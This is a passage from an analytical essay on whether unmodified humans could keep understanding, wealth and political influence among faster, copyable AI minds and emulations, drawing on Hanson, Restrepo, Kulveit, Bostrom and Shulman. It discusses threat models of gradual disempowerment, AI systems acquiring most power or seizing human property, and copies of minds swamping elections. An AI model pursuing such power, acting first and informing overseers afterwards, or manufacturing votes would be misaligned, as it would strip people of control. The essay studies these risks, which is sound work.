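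Defenders of the threshold reply that there may be nothing of that kind left to acquire. A reader of the essay suggests that language might make a mind "cognitively complete", able to represent anything about the outside world and draw any inference from it. Computer science has a more exact version of this idea. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pen and enough paper can follow the same steps. If the thinking of future minds is computation, then a human could in principle work through any of it, which an amoeba could not do.

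The qualifier "in principle" sets aside practical limits on speed and understanding. At one step per second, without sleeping, a person would need about 31,700 years to carry out a trillion steps. Many present-day computer chips can do that many in a second or less. A person who finished might still have no idea what the steps were for, because carrying out a procedure isn't the same as understanding it. People also differ in what they can learn. Some adults never understand decimal points, let alone calculus, and it is not obvious that a few more centuries of lessons would help all of them.

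People rarely need every step. A good explanation of a weather forecast leaves out almost all of the calculation. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they can quickly check that 89 times 97 is correct. With the help of tools, humans might be able to check some of what future minds told them in the same way. Other answers, such as a prediction that a new constitution will work well for 500 years, can't be checked so easily.

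The threshold argument makes it fairly likely that humans could understand a good deal of what future minds explained to them, but it gives much less reason to think humans would keep their power. The essay accepts that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth even if none of them was a god, because they could copy themselves and run faster. Another reader thinks that a genius running at 10,000 times human speed on 10,000 times as many cores would already count as a god. If each core ran a separate copy at that speed, the copies would together do 100 million years of thinking in a calendar year. Humans could still talk to these minds if they were a crowd of geniuses and not one incomprehensible mind.

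### A conversation at 1,000 times human speed

Talking to more advanced minds could be awkward. For example, a farmer might ask an emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed to renew the lease on her land.

| Step | Time for the farmer | Time for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for a new lease | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| It makes an offer, slowly enough for her to follow | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
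| She thinks about the offer | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| She accepts | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Whole conversation | 32 seconds | 8.9 hours |

Few humans would spend a working day listening to half a minute of speech, and the emulation doesn't have to. If the farmer sends her question in writing, the emulation can read it in what feels like a few seconds and do something else until she answers. It could also talk to her through a copy of itself running at human speed, which would need only about a thousandth of the computing power. So a difference in speed alone need not prevent people from being understood.

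But they would make humans slow correspondents. If the farmer sleeps on the offer for eight hours, the emulation waits for 333 of its days. In the eighteenth century, a letter from London to Calcutta and the reply could take a year or more. The East India Company managed to run its business this way, but its officials in India often made decisions first and told London afterwards. Fast minds could easily fall into the same habit, even if they had nothing against humans and answered every message.

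The amount of material is a further difficulty. If a thousand minds at this speed each wrote one book for every year they experienced, they would publish a million books per calendar year. A person who read one a week would finish 52. She might understand any single book perfectly, but she would depend on others to tell her which ones mattered. Readers already have this problem with human libraries, though on a much smaller scale.

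### Many abilities and no single ladder

Any claim about a gap between minds assumes a scale for measuring it. *The Concept of the Posthuman* (Wennemann, 2016) describes the "great chain of being", a single order in which everything has a place, from the barest kind of existence up to God. The historian Arthur Lovejoy traced this idea back to Plato. The amoeba comparison uses the same kind of ranking and places future minds near the top.

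The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the ladder in his exchange with Aaronson, when GPT-3 was still a leading language model. Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real in humans. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. The writer Sarah Constantin had asked, in effect, why one couldn't imagine a being with much more *g* than any human. Pinker replied that *g* describes differences within the narrow human range. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but he argued that the score doesn't explain how bodies work and that extending it to a "superathlete" is fantasy.

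He also compared superintelligence to superpowers. In comic books, Superman has the combined abilities to fly, see through walls and lift a car. Real machines can fly and detect X-rays too, but each uses its own technology, and no single property called "superpower" explains all these abilities.

Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a machine for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums. The sceptic reasonably asks why anyone would expect a single device to do such different things, but one device now does them all. Aaronson also asked what would happen once machines could do everything important much better than humans. Pinker thought the word "everything" concealed a huge number of hard problems. For example, he said machines seemed years if not decades away from driving better than humans. He also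 recalled the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people in the 1960s expected and never got.

Aaronson thought much of this depended on the timescale, and for a future of thousands of years he is surely right. Pinker doubted that machines would master difficult tasks quickly, but self-driving taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and the speed of progress matters little over 5,000 years. He also doubted that abilities form a single scale, which is a question that doesn't depend on the timescale.

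Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop that second line of thought. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The possible goals and environments are extremely numerous, and no neutral method exists for listing them or deciding how much each should count. A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a machine and a human get these scores out of 100:

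| | Arithmetic | Reading | Dexterity | Average, all equal | Average, dexterity counting for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63 | 46 |
| Human | 20 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 66 |

The machine is more intelligent if the three abilities are weighted equally, but the human is if dexterity counts for 60 percent and the other two for 20 percent each. We can't tell from the scores which weights are correct. Likewise, "as far above us as we are above amoebas" has no definite meaning until someone chooses which abilities to count and how to weight them.

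But if the machine's dexterity rises to 95, it beats the human at all three tasks and comes out ahead whatever the weights are. Similarly, future minds could surpass humans at every intellectual task that anyone cares about, even if there is no single scale of intelligence, just as humans surpass amoebas at almost everything that involves information. We would be behind even though we couldn't state the size of the gap.

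Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely to happen in every area. They expect AI to be a *strange intelligence*, which combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few humans would make. They expect humans to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the machines' architecture differs from ours. That seems plausible for the coming years. It is less plausible in the very long run, because emulations share the human mental architecture. A society that included them could have any intellectual strengths that unmodified humans had.

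The idea of strange intelligence may be more useful for thinking about how minds judge each other. An image-recognition program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle looks stupid to us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Future minds will presumably find some human errors just as absurd. If they concluded from a few such errors that humans were hardly better than amoebas, they would be making the same mistake that people often make about machines.

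### What present-day systems can show

Today's AI systems are ahead of humans in some respects and behind in others. In 2025, Pothos and Widdows judged that artificial agents exceed humans in essentially all processing characteristics, such as speed, memory and absorbing information, and that most chatbots use language about as well as humans. They saw the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness as the remaining limits. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel noted that language models could score above the human average on IQ tests and take in vast amounts of text, but that AI systems still struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably or match human dexterity.

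This is good evidence that a mind can be far ahead of humans in one respect and behind in another. But the abilities of 2026 systems are very weak evidence about what minds will be able to do in the year 5000. Lists of what machines can't do tend to go out of date quickly, and critics often raise their standards once machines meet them, as they did after computers mastered chess. However, rapid progress so far doesn't prove that nothing will stop it.

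### Where humans differ from amoebas

Suppose that future minds do surpass humans at everything. Humans would still differ from amoebas in several ways that matter for social status.

- Humans can speak. A future mind that wanted to know whether its plans would hurt people could ask them. An amoeba may move away from a harmful chemical, but it can't explain what is wrong or suggest an alternative.
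- They can make promises and remember the promises of others. This allows for contracts and treaties, even between parties of very unequal strength.
- Because humans understand what property is, they can own things, keep records of what they own, and notice if someone takes it. Whether they could hold on to it is another matter.
- Humans can object. They can refuse an order, go to court or organise a protest, and they can give reasons that a stronger mind might come to accept.
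- The first artificial minds and emulations will have come from human work, and their successors could know this from the records. No amoeba designed a human. Present-day amoebas aren't even our ancestors, only very distant relatives. Whether the newer minds would honour their makers is a separate question.

A being needs most of these abilities to make use of rights. Giving an amoeba the right to sue would be pointless, since it couldn't know it had been wronged. Humans would know, and could use such a right even if they were much less intelligent than the judge.

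Having these abilities does not guarantee that anyone will grant the rights. Enslaved people in America could speak, promise and object, and many of their owners understood them. In 1781, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts called Elizabeth Freeman sued for her freedom and won. Dred Scott also sued, but in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against him and held that Black Americans could not be citizens. The outcomes differed because of the law and the people who applied it, not because of intelligence. A being can therefore have every ability on the list and still have no standing. This makes the amoeba comparison a poor guide, since humans could do far better than amoebas among minds that vastly surpassed them, or lose their rights to minds that were only slightly more advanced.

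### Amoebas still thrive

Amoebas are doing well. They live in soil, in fresh water and inside animals, and most people rarely think about them. Humans fight the species that causes amoebic dysentery and leave nearly all the others alone. So the comparison is a stronger reason to expect unmodified humans to lose their social status than to expect them to die out.

Humans couldn't rely on the same indifference, since future minds might have other plans for the farmland. Agüera y Arcas suggests that humans could find a new niche or become partners of the newer minds, which would at least give those minds a reason to keep them. But such a partnership can leave one partner unable to live on its own, as happened to mitochondria, which supply our cells with most of their energy. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that settled inside larger cells well over a billion years ago. Mitochondria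 are now hugely numerous, but human mitochondria have only 37 genes left. If humans became partners of that kind, they might last a very long time, but they would no longer be unmodified.

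## Living on wealth when human work no longer pays

Humans who stayed independent of the newer minds would still need food and housing, which most people now pay for by working. If minds that do the same work become cheap to copy, people may have to live on what they own or on what others give them.

### What copying does to wages

Suppose a translator earns $200 a day and needs $10 a day for minimal food and shelter. Then an emulation of an equally good translator comes on the market. Renting the computer to run it costs $20 a day, including power and cooling. The human translator's wage would probably fall in three steps.

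1. The most she can charge is whatever the emulation charges, because her clients can switch to it.
2. At first the emulation might charge $150. But whoever runs it then makes $130 a day and can make more by copying it, and so can their competitors. They keep adding copies until there is so much translation on offer that the price is close to $20.
3. Computers get cheaper. If the rent halves every five years, it is $1.25 a day after 20 years. The translator's body still needs food and warmth, and those don't get cheaper just because chips do.

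She could retrain, but the same thing would happen in any other job that emulations can do. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that fast copying would push wages down while total wealth rose. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within a factor of about four of the cost of an emulation's hardware and utilities, once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Four times $1.25 is $5, half of what the translator needs to stay alive.

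This depends on cheap hardware. Hanson estimates that an emulation running at human speed would use much less energy than a human brain, which uses about 20 watts. He was replying to Steve Fuller, who had reviewed the book and thinks computers that do everything a brain does may never be practical because of the energy they need. It also depends on nobody limiting the number of copies. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could limit them, but only with a great deal of surveillance.

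Bill Woolsey, an Econlib reader, asked why anyone would want so many emulations. He argued that human populations used to grow until people were poor because people wanted sex and had children as a result, and that no similar desire leads to copies. But profit is enough reason to copy the translator as long as someone buys the work.

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson compares humans to horses, which lost nearly all transport work to cars but, unlike humans, could not own things. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. He thinks humans could keep many jobs alongside machines that are very different from them, but emulations are so similar to humans that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at almost all jobs.

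### Comparative advantage without a living wage

Economists often answer this kind of worry with comparative advantage, an idea from David Ricardo's work of 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an emulation with a robot body and a human can do the following in an hour:

| | Pages translated | Or rooms cleaned | Pages given up per room |
|---|---|---|---|
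| Emulation | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The emulation is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to clean a room, it could translate two pages, while the human could translate only a fifth of a page in the time she takes. If they trade one page per room, the human can clean five rooms and get five pages in the time she would need to translate one herself. The emulation gets each room cleaned in exchange for one page, instead of giving up two to clean it itself.

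So the human always has something worth selling. But the emulation won't give more than two pages for cleaning a room, since beyond that it would do better to clean the room itself. The human earns at most 10 pages an hour, half of what the emulation produces. If competition has pushed the emulation's earnings down to 10 cents an hour, she gets at most 5 cents, or 60 cents for a 12-hour day. She can't afford to eat on that, even though both sides gain from the trade.

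Ricardo's argument compares trading with not trading. A farmer who grows her own food can survive without trade, so any trade she agrees to is an improvement, but someone with no land lacks that fallback. If the newer minds want farmland for solar panels or data centres, they will bid up the price of land and therefore of food. A cleaner's wage could then buy less bread even if it bought more pages of translation.

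### Economic models of full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, or *compute*. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size while everything else grows. He finds that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it beside them and keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. Either way,

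wage ≤ value of one unit of compute × compute needed to do the same work

If wages were higher than that, employers would use the compute. It also follows that

labour's share of income ≤ human compute / (human compute + all other compute)

Restrepo cites estimates of the human brain's computing power as high as about 10^18 operations per second, which would give 8 billion brains a total of 8 × 10^27. He estimates that all of today's computers together perform about 10^21. If computers reached 10^30, labour would earn at most 0.8 percent of all income. His upper estimate for the distant future is 10^54, at which point labour's share would be negligible.

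Restrepo also explains why humans wouldn't keep some of the bottleneck work through comparative advantage. The machines' part of the economy would keep expanding while the human part stayed the same size and limited the growth of the whole economy, so using machines in the human part would become profitable too.

Wages could fall well before machines can do all human work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), automation first raises wages and then lowers them. They stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital, and drop sharply once an extra machine can replace an extra worker.

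Even so, Restrepo is fairly optimistic about wages in absolute terms. He imagines sending a small group of workers to a zone without advanced AI, where they produce what they did before. If they could earn more there than outside, competitive markets would already have moved them, so wages as a whole can't be lower than they were. But people in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to compete with the machine economy for both. Restrepo accepts that this breaks the argument, but replies that wages and rents together would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns her fields, but not a tenant, unless her landlord shared the gains.

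Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt the gains for another reason. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but some work is already automated, and automating the rest might leave workers worse off. Thompson et al. also warn that the owners of AI firms could become powerful enough that workers no longer receive what they add to output.

Other economists expect some human work to stay valuable. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that perception and movement, which humans find easy, can take enormous amounts of computing. If so, people could keep physical jobs for a long time, but they would keep them forever only if compute stopped growing or the work were impossible to automate. A limit on compute is conceivable, since Thompson and colleagues show yearly gains in microprocessor performance falling from 52 percent around 2000 to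 4 percent in 2015–2018. But the limit would have to be permanent to protect these jobs over thousands of years. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the bottleneck is that humans have to check what machines produce. This seems unlikely to last once there are emulations, because an emulation of a good inspector should be able to check whatever the inspector could.

Sport is a better case. Thompson and colleagues argue that human struggle is part of what makes it valuable, so no machine can supply the same thing. Restrepo would answer that people give up the human touch when the alternative is good enough, such as a tireless team of superhuman therapists. Even if fans insist on human athletes, they still need money for tickets, and if they live on investments, the athletes' wages only transfer wealth from some humans to others.

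### Hanson's retired humans

In Hanson's 2017 talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, humans must retire "at once, for good" and live on investments. Emulations soon greatly outnumber humans but crowd into a few dense cities, leaving most of the Earth to humans. The humans "start out owning all of the capital", so they get richer as the economy grows.

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects an economy run by brain emulations to double about once a month. A person whose investments kept pace would turn $100 into about $410,000 in a year and $1.7 billion in two. The economist Bryan Caplan, in his Econlib review of the book, thinks regulations and shortages would slow this growth enormously, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. If they doubled it from 3 to 6 percent a year, the same $100 would grow to about $112 in two years.

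When human work no longer pays, economic gains go to people who have investments. Hanson points out that most people own little besides their ability to work, and says that without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement they may starve. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans own about 1 percent of publicly traded shares. About half of this group's wealth is in property, mostly their own homes, which are of little use for building robots or data centres. Humanity could therefore be very rich on average while billions of people had no income.

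Hanson argues that emulations would let humans keep property for the same reasons that workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, even though retirees produce nothing. Workers have friends and relatives among the retirees. More importantly, both groups rely on the same laws, banks and governments, and robbing one group would make everyone else wonder who was next. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson says he described this to about 70 retired people, and many of them still thought that only empathy protected them. A reader replied that robots might well gang up on humans, because the two groups are so easy to tell apart. Spain's expulsion of its Jews in 1492 supports the reader's point. The Jews had about four months to sell what they owned and could not take gold or silver with them, yet this did not ruin Christian property owners.

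Hanson expects the age of emulations to end after a year or two and says he can't tell what would follow, so he does not claim that the arrangement would last. We can learn very little about the year 3000 from his scenario, but it is more useful as an account of how humans might begin a long future as owners.

### Are rich owners marginalised?

Hanson writes that humans would be marginalised, as foragers and subsistence farmers are today. Caplan thinks this is a strange use of the word, because nobody would call foragers marginalised if they owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, even if none of them ever ran a company. He expects the humans in Hanson's scenario to be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In a later exchange on Econlib, he asks whether anyone should feel sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble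 the cars themselves.

Hanson replied that he had chosen the word to acknowledge the concerns of people who dislike the idea of humans no longer being central. He agreed that humans "could for a while own most of the em world" and direct how its spare resources were spent. But in reply to another Econlib reader, he suggested considering how much control shareholders really have over public companies today. That reply seems stronger to me, because shareholders are hardly in charge of a company whose managers think a thousand times faster and experience four months in the time a shareholder takes to read a report.

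Neither Caplan nor Hanson forecasts what share of wealth humans would keep. Caplan's 90 percent figure comes from his comparison with foragers. Hanson says humans would own everything at the start and most things "for a while", but he gives no figure for later.

Caplan also attacks the retiree argument. Emulations would live through millennia in a single human year, he says, so even if each generation of them had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. That takes about 100 generations a year:

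1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years per generation, there would be 40 generations a year, and the risk of humans losing their property would be 18 percent a year, which is still hopeless over long periods. A thousand calendar years would contain 40,000 generations, so the risk per generation would have to be below about 1 in 58,000 for humans to have an even chance of keeping their property that long.

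Hanson answered that "a reasonable hope" is not a guarantee, which is fair but doesn't change the arithmetic. A better answer might be that the risks are not independent from one generation to the next. If 1,000 generations have respected human property, the next one probably grew up with laws and habits that make it likely to do the same. Seizing farmland also takes physical work, which can't speed up as much as thought. Caplan isn't worried, because he expects people to copy only docile workers.

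### A small share of a larger total

Even if nobody takes anything from humans, their share could shrink to almost nothing. Suppose humans start with Caplan's 90 percent and the wealth of all other owners grows slightly faster than theirs. Then

human share = 1 / (1 + (1/9) × e^(gap × years))

where the gap is the difference between the two growth rates.

| Years | Human share, gap of 1 percentage point | Human share, gap of 0.1 points |
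|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 77% | 89% |
| 220 | 50% | 88% |
| 500 | 6% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 77% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 6% |

Humans' wealth could easily grow one percentage point a year more slowly than other owners' wealth. This would happen if both earned the same returns but humans spent an extra 1 percent of their wealth each year on food, houses and holidays.

Trammell and Patel make a similar argument about rich and poor families. In the past, they say, piling up capital lowered its returns, because a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, and wages rose as capital became plentiful. Once robots can use the hammers, this check on inequality disappears. Nearly everything eventually belongs to those who started out richest, saved the most, took the right amount of risk and bound their heirs to do the same. A family that squanders its fortune can't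 earn it back by working. A commenter on the essay goes further and expects AI systems to end up with the capital, because they would know better than any human which new investments were worth having.

It is less clear that the wealth of ordinary emulations would grow faster than that of human owners. In Hanson's scenario, emulations earn barely enough to keep running, so they would have little to save. The faster-growing fortunes would more likely belong to firms or to what Hanson calls clans. A clan consists of all the copies of one person, who pool their money.

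In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi complains that people in debates like this often leave key assumptions unstated. The table's main assumption is that the gap stays constant for a thousand years. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) lists some of the factors that Trammell and Patel's argument ties together, such as differences in returns, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Any of these could change many times in a millennium.

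Even a small share of total wealth might be plenty for humans to live on. Human wealth growing by 1 percent a year would be about 22,000 times as large after 1,000 years. Giving 8 billion people $10 a day costs $29 trillion a year, or about a quarter of what the world produces now. In an economy 1,000 times as large, it would cost about 0.025 percent of output. The 0.04 percent share would cover that if nearly all income came from capital and food and housing had not become more expensive.

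Total wealth may not keep growing fast enough to make up for humans' shrinking share of it. Trammell and Patel put the share of income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 percent and expect it to stay low for a long time, but they think it would presumably rise to 100 percent if robot factories and solar panels filled the world. Total wealth could not grow much after that, so a smaller share would leave humans with less in absolute terms. If humans owned 0.04 percent of the Earth's land, for example, 8 billion people would have an area slightly smaller than Latvia, and it would be about three times as crowded as Manila.

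Transfers could stop the decline quite cheaply. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving a "small sliver" of the rapidly growing output to workers whose labour has lost its value. For wealth, the tax on other owners that would hold the human share steady is

tax rate = gap × human share

With a gap of one percentage point and a human share of 10 percent, other owners would have to hand over 0.1 percent of their wealth each year, or 0.01 percent if the human share had already fallen to 1 percent. Trammell and Patel favour much heavier taxes because they also want to limit inequality among humans, and they warn that owners would move their capital to wherever taxes were lowest. Whether humans could get even the small tax passed depends on how much political influence they still had.

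### How long property has lasted

All of these calculations assume that property rights hold, and their record over the past thousand years is mixed at best. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses in England and Wales and took their property, although some had held their land since before the Norman Conquest. France nationalised the Church's land in 1789. After the revolution of 1917, the new Russian government abolished private ownership of land without compensation, then refused to pay its predecessor's debts.

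The formula for the chance of surviving natural disasters also applies to confiscation. If seizures come once every 300 years on average, property has about a 4 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance, they would have to come no more than once every 1,400 years or so on average. Owning property in many countries helps when each government can seize only what is in its own territory. Henry VIII, for example, could not seize monasteries in Bavaria. It would not protect owners from a singleton, which could seize property in every country.

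Inflation can ruin owners without anyone taking their property. In 1914 a US dollar cost 4.2 German marks, and by November 1923 it cost 4.2 trillion. People who had put their savings in German government bonds still owned them, but the bonds were worth almost nothing. Yale University has a bond that a Dutch water board issued in 1648. The board's successor still pays interest on it more than 370 years later, but the payments come to only about 11 euros a year, far too little to live on.

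Some endowments have done much better. Merton College in Oxford has had one since 1264. The banker Jakob Fugger founded a housing estate for the poor in Augsburg in 1521, and its residents still pay only 0.88 euros a year in rent. Much of the estate's funding comes from forests, which keep growing whatever happens to the currency. However, these endowments survived, and people rarely hear about the ones that failed.

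Benjamin Franklin left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each in 1790, to lend out and invest for 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Their annual growth differed by roughly half a percentage point, including the effect of whatever each city spent. So gaps like those in the table can develop between two funds that started with the same money and instructions.

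The closest parallel to Hanson's starting point may be the Native Americans, who once held all the land in what is now the United States and were later outnumbered. By 1887 they had about 138 million acres, or 7 percent of the 48 adjoining states. A law passed that year divided much of the remaining tribal land into individual plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. By 1934 they had about 48 million acres. Most of the losses after 1887 happened through statutes, sales and courts that other Americans continued to trust with their own farms.

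## Keeping a say in how the world is run

When Congress began to break up tribal land in 1887, most Native Americans were not citizens and could not vote in congressional elections. Congress made the rest of them citizens in 1924, after they had lost much of the land. Humans who lived off their property among more advanced minds would similarly depend on property law, so they would need some influence over whoever wrote it.

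Governments have often extended political rights when they needed something from people. Before the First World War, about 40 percent of British men could not vote. In 1918, after the state had relied for four years on men as soldiers and women as factory workers, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much of modern politics works like this. States rely on their citizens for taxes, work and military service, which gives even selfish rulers a reason to educate people and listen to them. Rulers would lose that reason if machines supplied all three.

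### Losing influence without a takeover

For a present-day democracy, the process might go roughly like this:

1. AI systems do most of the work, so the government gets most of its revenue from the profits of AI firms. It no longer loses much money when citizens are poor, badly educated or on strike.
2. Machines replace soldiers, police officers and officials. Until now, every government has had to keep its own forces on its side, and a soldier could refuse to fire on a crowd.
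3. Better surveillance lets the government predict protests and stop them early, so people can no longer threaten a revolution as a last resort.
4. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means.

This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants. Each step makes the next one harder to prevent. Voters could in principle ban automated police, but by then the firms that sell them would have more money for lobbying, and voters without wages would have less bargaining power.

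Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with a monthly payment to everyone. People can eat again, but the government, which used to depend on their taxes, now has economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which fund themselves from oil or similar income, as a partial preview. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

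Owning a great deal would not necessarily help humans keep their influence. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but have less and less influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare the relative kind to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider audience than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. Unmodified humans could likewise have a rich culture of their own but little say in how the world is run.

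The paper's remedies include human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the more firms gain by getting around it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind its rivals.

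### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes things worse. In it, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. People also react to what they expect. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank collapse. Similarly, people who expected machines to displace them might start a major political conflict long before the machines could do so. Jedlička calls such a break a *social singularity* and thinks it could divert or reverse the trends that gradual scenarios extend into the future.

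Human opposition is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth change in the coming decades. But strikes work because employers need workers, and mutinies work because generals need soldiers, so opponents would have to win while people were still needed, and the result would then have to last. A constitutional right with, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeal each year would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving for 5,000.

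Another objection is that people who aren't needed still have rights. Retired people vote, and so do people too ill to work. However, their ties to people who do work protect them, as in Hanson's argument about retirees. No country has yet had a population in which nobody was needed.

Norway is a more encouraging case. It has earned enormous sums from oil and gas since the 1970s and is still a democracy, perhaps because all Norwegian men had the vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. Its history suggests that political rights are safer if they are well established before the money arrives. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to run its ministries and police, so it tests only part of the argument.

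### Bostrom's evolutionary argument

Bostrom thinks competition would eventually hurt a country that protected its people's influence at some cost to its economy. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he is concerned with *eudaemonic agents*, by which he means conscious beings that spend time and resources on things they value for their own sake, such as humour, love, art, sport and conversation.

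In one of his scenarios, emulations hire outside software to do their arithmetic, then to handle language, and finally to make their personal decisions. An emulation that prefers to do these things itself, like someone who knits her own cardigans, may enjoy it but produces less than its competitors, which can afford more copies of themselves. Eventually the most successful systems may have no unified mind, and perhaps no consciousness. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work.

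Some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as they could. Even if they started as a small minority, their copies would come to dominate. Error checks during copying can stop random changes, but they would not prevent this.

A government could tax this behaviour and subsidise eudaemonic lives, but the competition would then continue between governments. If a protective country and its rival start with equal economies, and the protective country's grows by 2 percent a year while the rival's grows by 3 percent, the rival's economy will be about 130 times as large after 500 years. The protective country would have to drop its policy or risk becoming irrelevant. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process, because it has no external competitors.

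His argument depends on several assumptions, some of which he points out himself:

- Enjoying life has to be a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that this would be the default. Art and jokes might survive as a way of showing off ability, as a peacock's tail does, though he suspects that advanced minds would have cheaper ways to prove what they can do, such as an audit.
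- Stronger powers have to displace weaker ones. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and still exists, next to countries that could occupy it in a day. A slow-growing human country might also survive if taking it over was more trouble than it was worth.
- Weaker agents must not be able to secure a permanent place in a winning alliance. Bostrom thinks they might, if advanced minds could prove by mind-scanning that they would never break a commitment.
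- The singleton has to keep its protective policy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance, or even a moral code that enforces itself. He warns that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

Competition can defeat eudaemonic agents in two ways. They may lose their resources and die out, or they may continue in the same numbers while their share of the world's population and wealth falls towards zero. Bostrom regards both as disasters because of the wasted opportunity. For unmodified humans the difference is large, because in the second case they survive but have very little say in how the world is run.

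A singleton that followed Bostrom's advice would not necessarily protect unmodified humans, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. A world full of emulations who enjoyed humor and dancing would contain plenty of eudaemonic agents, even if the last biological human had died centuries earlier.

### One mind, one vote

Humans could also lose control of a democracy that followed its own rules perfectly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that fast copying could compress population changes that take humans centuries into a fraction of a lifetime. Suppose a country, or a world government, gives the vote to a million digital minds, and their number doubles every year. They outnumber 8 billion humans once

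1 million × 2^years > 8 billion

If a million advanced minds doubled in number every year, they would match the human population of about 8.2 billion in 13 years. Ten years later they would outnumber humans by about a thousand to one. The starting number makes surprisingly little difference. It would take 23 years starting from 1,000 minds and seven starting from 100 million. If the million doubled every month instead, they would need 13 months.

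Limited supplies of computers and electricity could slow this down. If each mind used 20 watts, as a human brain does, 8.2 billion of them would need about 164 gigawatts, or roughly 5 percent of the world's present electricity. If each used 700 watts, as a leading AI chip did a few years ago, they would need more electricity than the world now generates. The 13-year estimate therefore depends on efficient hardware as well as on the doubling rate.

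Elections could go wrong much earlier, because copies don't have to be a majority to decide a close result. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If running an emulation costs $20 a day, as in the translator example, a campaign could overcome that margin by running 538 copies of a loyal supporter on election day for less than $11,000. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate their production.

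The table compares some possible rules for a world with 8 billion humans and 8 trillion emulations, all of them copies of 1,000 people.

| Rule | Human share of political power | How humans could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 0.1% of votes | They already have |
| Half of all seats reserved for humans | 50% of seats | The majority amends the constitution |
| One vote per lineage, shared by all copies of a person | Nearly 100% of votes | Courts decide that copies have become separate people |
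| Separate jurisdictions | All votes in human territory, none elsewhere | A stronger neighbour interferes |
| Number of copies limited to the number of humans | 50% of votes | People make copies secretly |

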